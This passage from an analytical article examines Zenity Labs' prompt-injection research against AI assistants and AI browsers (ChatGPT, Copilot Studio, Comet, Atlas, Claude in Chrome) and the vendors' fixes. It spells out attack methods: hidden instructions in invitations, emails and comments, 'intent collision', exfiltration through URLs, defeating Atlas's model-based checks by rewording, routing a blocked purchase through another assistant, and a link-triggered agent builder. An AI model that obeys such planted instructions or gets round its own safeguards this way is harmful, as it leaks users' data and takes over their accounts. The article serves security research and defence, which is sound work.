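The label doesn't fit the uploaded-document version of the attack well, because someone who never gives ChatGPT a stranger's file is safe from it. Office workers already hear similar advice about email attachments. Zenity Labs responds that everyone uploads such files daily. That makes the precaution hard to keep, especially if a colleague planted the text, but users can still take it.

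The label fits the shared file better, because people can't easily stop a stranger from sharing a file with them. If an unrelated question is enough to make ChatGPT retrieve the file, the label is fair. If the victim has to point ChatGPT at the file, the attack differs little from the upload. Either way, the victim has to use ChatGPT, whereas the Copilot Studio agent started work by itself when an email arrived.

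Zenity's press release went further than the speakers did, describing all the attacks as working "without requiring any user action". That is wrong for the attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, even by Bargury's definition. Zenity Labs limits the claim to "several scenarios" on its campaign page. Some of the attacks need one bad click, according to WHY2025's abstract for *0click Enterprise compromise* (2025), a repeat of the talk three days later. TechSpot nevertheless called AgentFlayer a "true" zero-click threat.

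### What the vendors fixed

According to Zenity's press release, OpenAI issued patches, as did Microsoft for Copilot Studio, while "multiple vendors" declined to act because they considered the behaviour intended. SecurityWeek, citing Zenity, also reported that the vendors had marked everything except the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio issues "won't fix". The vendor replies Bargury published are more mixed.

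Cursor's response came closest to a refusal. The company called the problem a known issue and advised users to connect Cursor only to sources with trusted content and to shield sensitive files from it. The advice is sound but leaves the work to customers, and a company whose Jira accepts tickets from the public could follow it only by disconnecting Cursor from Jira.

Salesforce had told Zenity that its engineers were working on a fix, but it would not give a date and closed the case. It later told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025, almost four weeks before the talk. But *Prompt Mines*, which Zenity Labs published on 14 August, states that the attack still works. The article doesn't describe a new test, and Salesforce published no evidence with its statement, so the dispute is hard to settle. Both companies could be partly right if the fix stopped one version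 of the attack and Zenity had another.

Google told SecurityWeek that it had recently deployed "new, layered defenses that fix this type of issue". Bargury's summary from the same week lists the Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot reports as closed after more than 90 days and mentions no fix for either.

ChatGPT and Copilot Studio are therefore the only two products that both the vendor and Zenity treated as fixed. OpenAI paid Zenity $1,111 for the ChatGPT report. Bargury uses "fixed" to mean only that the injection his team had used no longer worked, and later findings justify this caution. In September 2025, a researcher at the security firm Radware reported another way to make ChatGPT leak data from Gmail, Google Drive and other connected services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December. Tenable's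 *HackedGPT* describes further flaws, including some in the newer GPT-5 model, that could expose users' memories and chat history.

All the AgentFlayer attacks were demonstrations. Fortune's *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (2025) called the one on ChatGPT a proof of concept, and Google told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice. Zenity's chief executive said in the company's press release that attackers "are already exploiting these systems in production", but the release contains no example.

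The month before, in July 2025, Bargury had investigated a real attack on an AI agent. An intruder with a stolen access token had added a malicious prompt to the code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon shipped the altered code to users, then released a clean version a little over a day later. Breaking into a product's own code, though, is a different kind of attack and harder than leaving a document where an assistant will read it.

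## The 2026 attacks on AI browsers and ChatGPT's agent builder

An AI browser is a web browser with an agent built in or added as an extension. When the user asks the agent to accept a meeting or buy a tablet, it reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms. It works in the user's browser session, so it can act on every site where the user is logged in.

Zenity attacked five of these products: Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. It disclosed the Comet attacks in March 2026 and presented the full set at Black Hat in August, the same week it announced its Series C. The attacks trick the agent rather than its user. Zenity named them PleaseFix after ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error message to get people to paste a harmful command into their own computer.

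### The same-origin policy and intent collision

People often have their bank, their mailbox and an unfamiliar website open at the same time. Since the mid-1990s, browsers have kept these apart with the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading or changing a page on another. A malicious site that loads the bank's page in a frame still can't see the balance.

An agent can get around this rule because it uses the browser as a person does, reading one tab and typing in another. A malicious page that can't reach the bank can try to make the agent go there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in several AI browsers the policy is now only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

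The two University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026 and demonstrated an attack on Atlas. Their page contained hidden instructions and a frame showing another site. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas typed a summary that included the other site's content into a form on the page, which sent it to the attacker. The attack works only on sites that allow other pages to display them in a frame. The agents in Gemini in Chrome, Claude and Comet also had the access such an attack needs, but the researchers didn't complete one against them.

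Zenity's attacks rely on a technique it calls intent collision, which Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* defines as the agent merging the user's request and the attacker's planted instructions into a single plan. Because a bare order to open someone's private files looks suspicious, the planted text presents opening them as a necessary step in the user's task, such as accepting a meeting. Intent collision is a way of writing an indirect prompt injection, and it exploits the same weakness as Zenity's 2024 and 2025 attacks.

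### Comet

The attack on Comet started with a calendar invitation from a stranger. The invitation described an ordinary job interview at the top, with instructions for the agent below many blank lines. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent read the whole invitation and followed the instructions to a website Zenity controlled, where it found more instructions.

Any browser can show the files on the computer it runs on if the user enters the right address, and Comet's agent could open them too. The website sent the agent to look for a particular file. Comet searched the folders, opened a file of dummy passwords, added the contents to a web address and visited it. Loading the address sent the data to the attacker, much as loading the image did in the 2025 attack on ChatGPT. In one run Comet displayed a warning after the data had been sent, and in another it worked in the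 background and displayed no warning.

Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* article describes how a similar invitation gave access to 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the user's vault automatically. The hijacked Comet opened the vault, revealed a stored password and sent it out.

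In a longer version of the attack, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself and collected the Secret Key, an extra code that 1Password requires on a new device. This locked the owner out and let the attacker log in. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented the takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords.

### ChatGPT Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes Atlas as the most hardened AI browser the team had tested; for example, its agent could not open local files. Zenity compromised the agent through a comment under a popular post on X. When a user reading the thread asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, the comment leads the agent to a fake sign-up page. The page presents the attacker's goals as tasks the agent must complete to sign up.

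Atlas had four checks that should have protected the user's WhatsApp account. One judged whether the page looked malicious, and another was a prompt-injection classifier. A third judged whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site, and the fourth was a standing instruction to ask before sending messages. All four relied on a model's judgement, and Zenity got past them by rewriting and rearranging the text of its attack. Atlas then opened WhatsApp's web version and used the victim's account to send a message to every contact. Atlas displayed its warning colour for sensitive sites throughout.

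In the second attack, a similar comment sent Atlas to Amazon, where it put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address. Atlas would not press the final purchase button, and after a couple of days of trying, Zenity concluded that this was a hard boundary. But Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, can place orders. The hijacked Atlas asked Rufus to buy what was in the cart. Rufus placed the order, then told the customer to expect an Xbox.

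OpenAI's block worked as designed, but it covered only the purchase button, not other ways to buy. OpenAI could have kept the agent away from Rufus, or from Amazon altogether, but only Amazon could have made Rufus check that a person was making the request.

### Claude in Chrome

Zenity attacked Claude in Chrome through an email with hidden instructions. The victim never opened the email and only asked Claude to summarize recent messages. The extension gives Claude a tool that runs code inside any open web page, with the user's login for that site. Claude refused code that looked harmful, so Zenity had it load a harmless-looking package from a server Zenity controlled.

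Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that the code copied the victim's Gmail inbox to Zenity's server while Claude produced the requested summary. The code also gave the attacker editing rights to every file in the victim's Google Drive, and changing the password would not revoke those rights.

Zenity then used its access to the mailbox to take over other accounts. To get into Slack, the attacker starts a login in the victim's name, and Slack emails the victim a code. The script in the victim's browser reads the code and sends it to the attacker. Zenity took over accounts on X and on Claude itself in similar ways. The Claude account contained the victim's past chats and connections to other services.

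The extension has a mode in which Claude asks before acting. The email theft worked in this mode too, because the code tool didn't need approval for each site. In the Drive attack, the planted text made Claude add Google Drive to its plan, but the victim had to approve the plan in this mode. Zenity advertises every PleaseFix attack as needing "zero human intervention", but a careful user could have asked why a summary of emails required access to Drive.

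Roesner and Kohlbrenner single out this extension for particular caution because it can run code in web pages. They have no security product to sell, so their warning is useful support for Zenity's choice of target.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* gives much less detail about Google's and Microsoft's browsers. Gemini in Chrome gave the attacker control of the victim's computer through a programming tool running on it, and Copilot in Edge corrupted a database.

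### How the vendors responded

| Finding | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, local files | 22 October 2025 | Perplexity rated it critical, issued a block on 23 January 2026 and extended it on 11 February |
| Comet, password vault | 3 November 2025 | 1Password added optional protections by 30 January 2026, and Perplexity added further measures by 13 February |
| Claude in Chrome | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | Anthropic's reporting programme closed the first report as "informative"; Anthropic ruled the second ineligible on 27 January |
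| ChatGPT Atlas | 11 January 2026 | OpenAI acknowledged the risk on 17 February |

Perplexity's block on local files was a hard boundary, and Zenity praised it. But Zenity got past the first version within four days by writing the files' address in a different form. Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the extended block worked, yet it reports a second bypass on its campaign page, also based on the form of the address. It doesn't say there when the bypass happened or whether Perplexity has fixed it.

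Two gaps in one address filter are weak evidence for Zenity's conclusion that there is "almost always another way to the same destination". Both gaps were ordinary programming mistakes, which a programmer can fix permanently.

In response to the password vault attack, Perplexity improved its detection of injections and made the agent ask for confirmation more often. It also let customers bar the agent from chosen sites, which would have stopped the attack completely. 1Password, which said the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its own product, let users turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. Customers had to switch on the site block and 1Password's new settings themselves. Zenity (2026) nevertheless said in its March press release that Perplexity had addressed "the underlying browser-side agent execution issue" before publication. That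 was a fair description of the fix for the file attack at the time, but it overstated the fix for the vault attack.

Anthropic's response is harder to interpret. HackerOne, the service that handled the reports, labels a report "informative" when it contains useful information but doesn't call for immediate action. The label doesn't mean Anthropic disputed the attack. Zenity Labs gives no reason for the ruling on the second report.

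SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that the Atlas and Claude findings "remain unpatched". Zenity Labs wrote the same month that the risks in Claude in Chrome persisted, but it did not describe a new test or name the model it had used.

In *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed that it had strengthened Atlas after Zenity's report and extended the same measures to the browser functions in the ChatGPT app. This account and SecurityWeek's can both be true if OpenAI made the attacks harder without removing the weakness.

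OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August, days after the talk. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that Atlas's browsing agent would move into a new ChatGPT desktop app. The Atlas attacks therefore no longer threaten anyone in their original form, but people still use a similar agent. *Grand Theft Atlas* reports no test of the new app.

It is unclear how the companies behind Gemini and Edge responded. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some of the five companies issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended, but it does not give every company's response.

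### Can vendors patch it?

"This is not a bug we can patch away," Bargury told CTech. He argues that an AI browser has to read content from strangers to be useful, that the model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in that content, and that the agent acts with the user's logins on every site. If all three are true, anyone who can get the agent to read their text might be able to use those logins, and the vendor has no single faulty line of code to correct.

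A statement from OpenAI supports the premise about the model, even though the company has good reason to deny it. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025) and compared it to scams aimed at people. Agents can still differ in how easy they are to hijack.

Vendors try to reduce the risk with several layers of defence. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it offered one mode in which the agent works without the user's logins and another that requires the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also had systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If four independent checks each missed one attack in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past them all. Zenity's results suggest that the four checks in Atlas were far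 from independent, since much the same rewriting defeated all of them.

A stronger objection is that the findings may be out of date. Zenity reported the Claude and Atlas findings between December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and training may have made them better at resisting injections. The August articles report no results on these newer models.

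Zenity also gives no success rates for the older attacks, only videos and working examples. *PerplexedBrowser* comes closest, claiming that an attacker can practise on their own copy of Comet until an invitation works "reliably" across many ordinary requests, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or successes. The Atlas article says the agent was more likely to continue under some conditions than others, again without counts.

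A developer can measure how often a newer model resists a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who keeps revising the text will succeed more often than that figure suggests. Even a model that is much safer for each user can still be worth attacking if many agents read the same text. For example, if a model obeys a planted comment only once in a thousand times and 10,000 agents read the comment, about ten users are still hijacked.

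Bargury's argument is weakest on the agent's access, because vendors can change that access without improving the model's ability to recognise instructions. In *PleaseFix* (2026), the summary of another talk, Bargury himself calls the access "design choices, not vulnerabilities". *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security research firm Trail of Bits, recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. If software had limited Atlas to the sites needed for a newsletter sign-up, the planted comment could not have led it to WhatsApp. Such a limit would protect Gmail less well when the user asks for a summary of their email, because the agent has to open the mailbox.

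Some products already restrict their agents more. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security than the others but more limited agents. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded their research. Zenity's later results on Edge show that a more restricted browser is not necessarily safe.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (November 2026) described a flaw, since patched, that let data escape from ChatGPT's most restrictive setting.

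Bargury is right that no single patch will make an agent with unrestricted access safe while its model can still mistake content for instructions. But vendors can set strict limits in code, as *Grand Theft Atlas* recommends, and Perplexity's site block shows that a vendor can add one within months. Such limits reduce what the agent can do for its user, which may be why Perplexity left the block off by default.

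### AgentForger

Another Zenity finding from 2026 was much easier to fix. OpenAI's Workspace Agents lets employees build agents by describing them to ChatGPT. The agents can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and run on a schedule. Zenity Labs found that one click on a crafted link could make the builder create an agent for an attacker, and named the attack AgentForger.

The attack on ChatGPT's Workspace Agents builder used cross-site request forgery, an old type of web flaw in which a logged-in user's browser sends a request that an attacker prepared, and the site accepts it as the user's own. The builder accepted a first instruction from a link and ran it as soon as the page opened, without asking the user to confirm. The link led to ChatGPT's real website, so checking the domain would not have revealed the attack.

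The victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one service. In Zenity's test, the builder gave the new agent the employee's existing connections and turned off the approval step for Outlook. It then published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, followed their instructions and sent back the results. The employee didn't have to click anything else or keep ChatGPT open.

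Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. The public learned of it in late July, when TechRadar covered the research in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

OpenAI could act within four days because the builder didn't need to act on a link without the user's consent. Users lose almost nothing when that behaviour is removed, whereas an AI browser that stopped reading web pages would be useless. Zenity also found that the same instructions that created an agent could switch off its approval step. Zenity didn't say in its article whether OpenAI changed that too. If OpenAI didn't, an attacker who found another way to give the builder instructions could still create an agent that acts without asking for approval.
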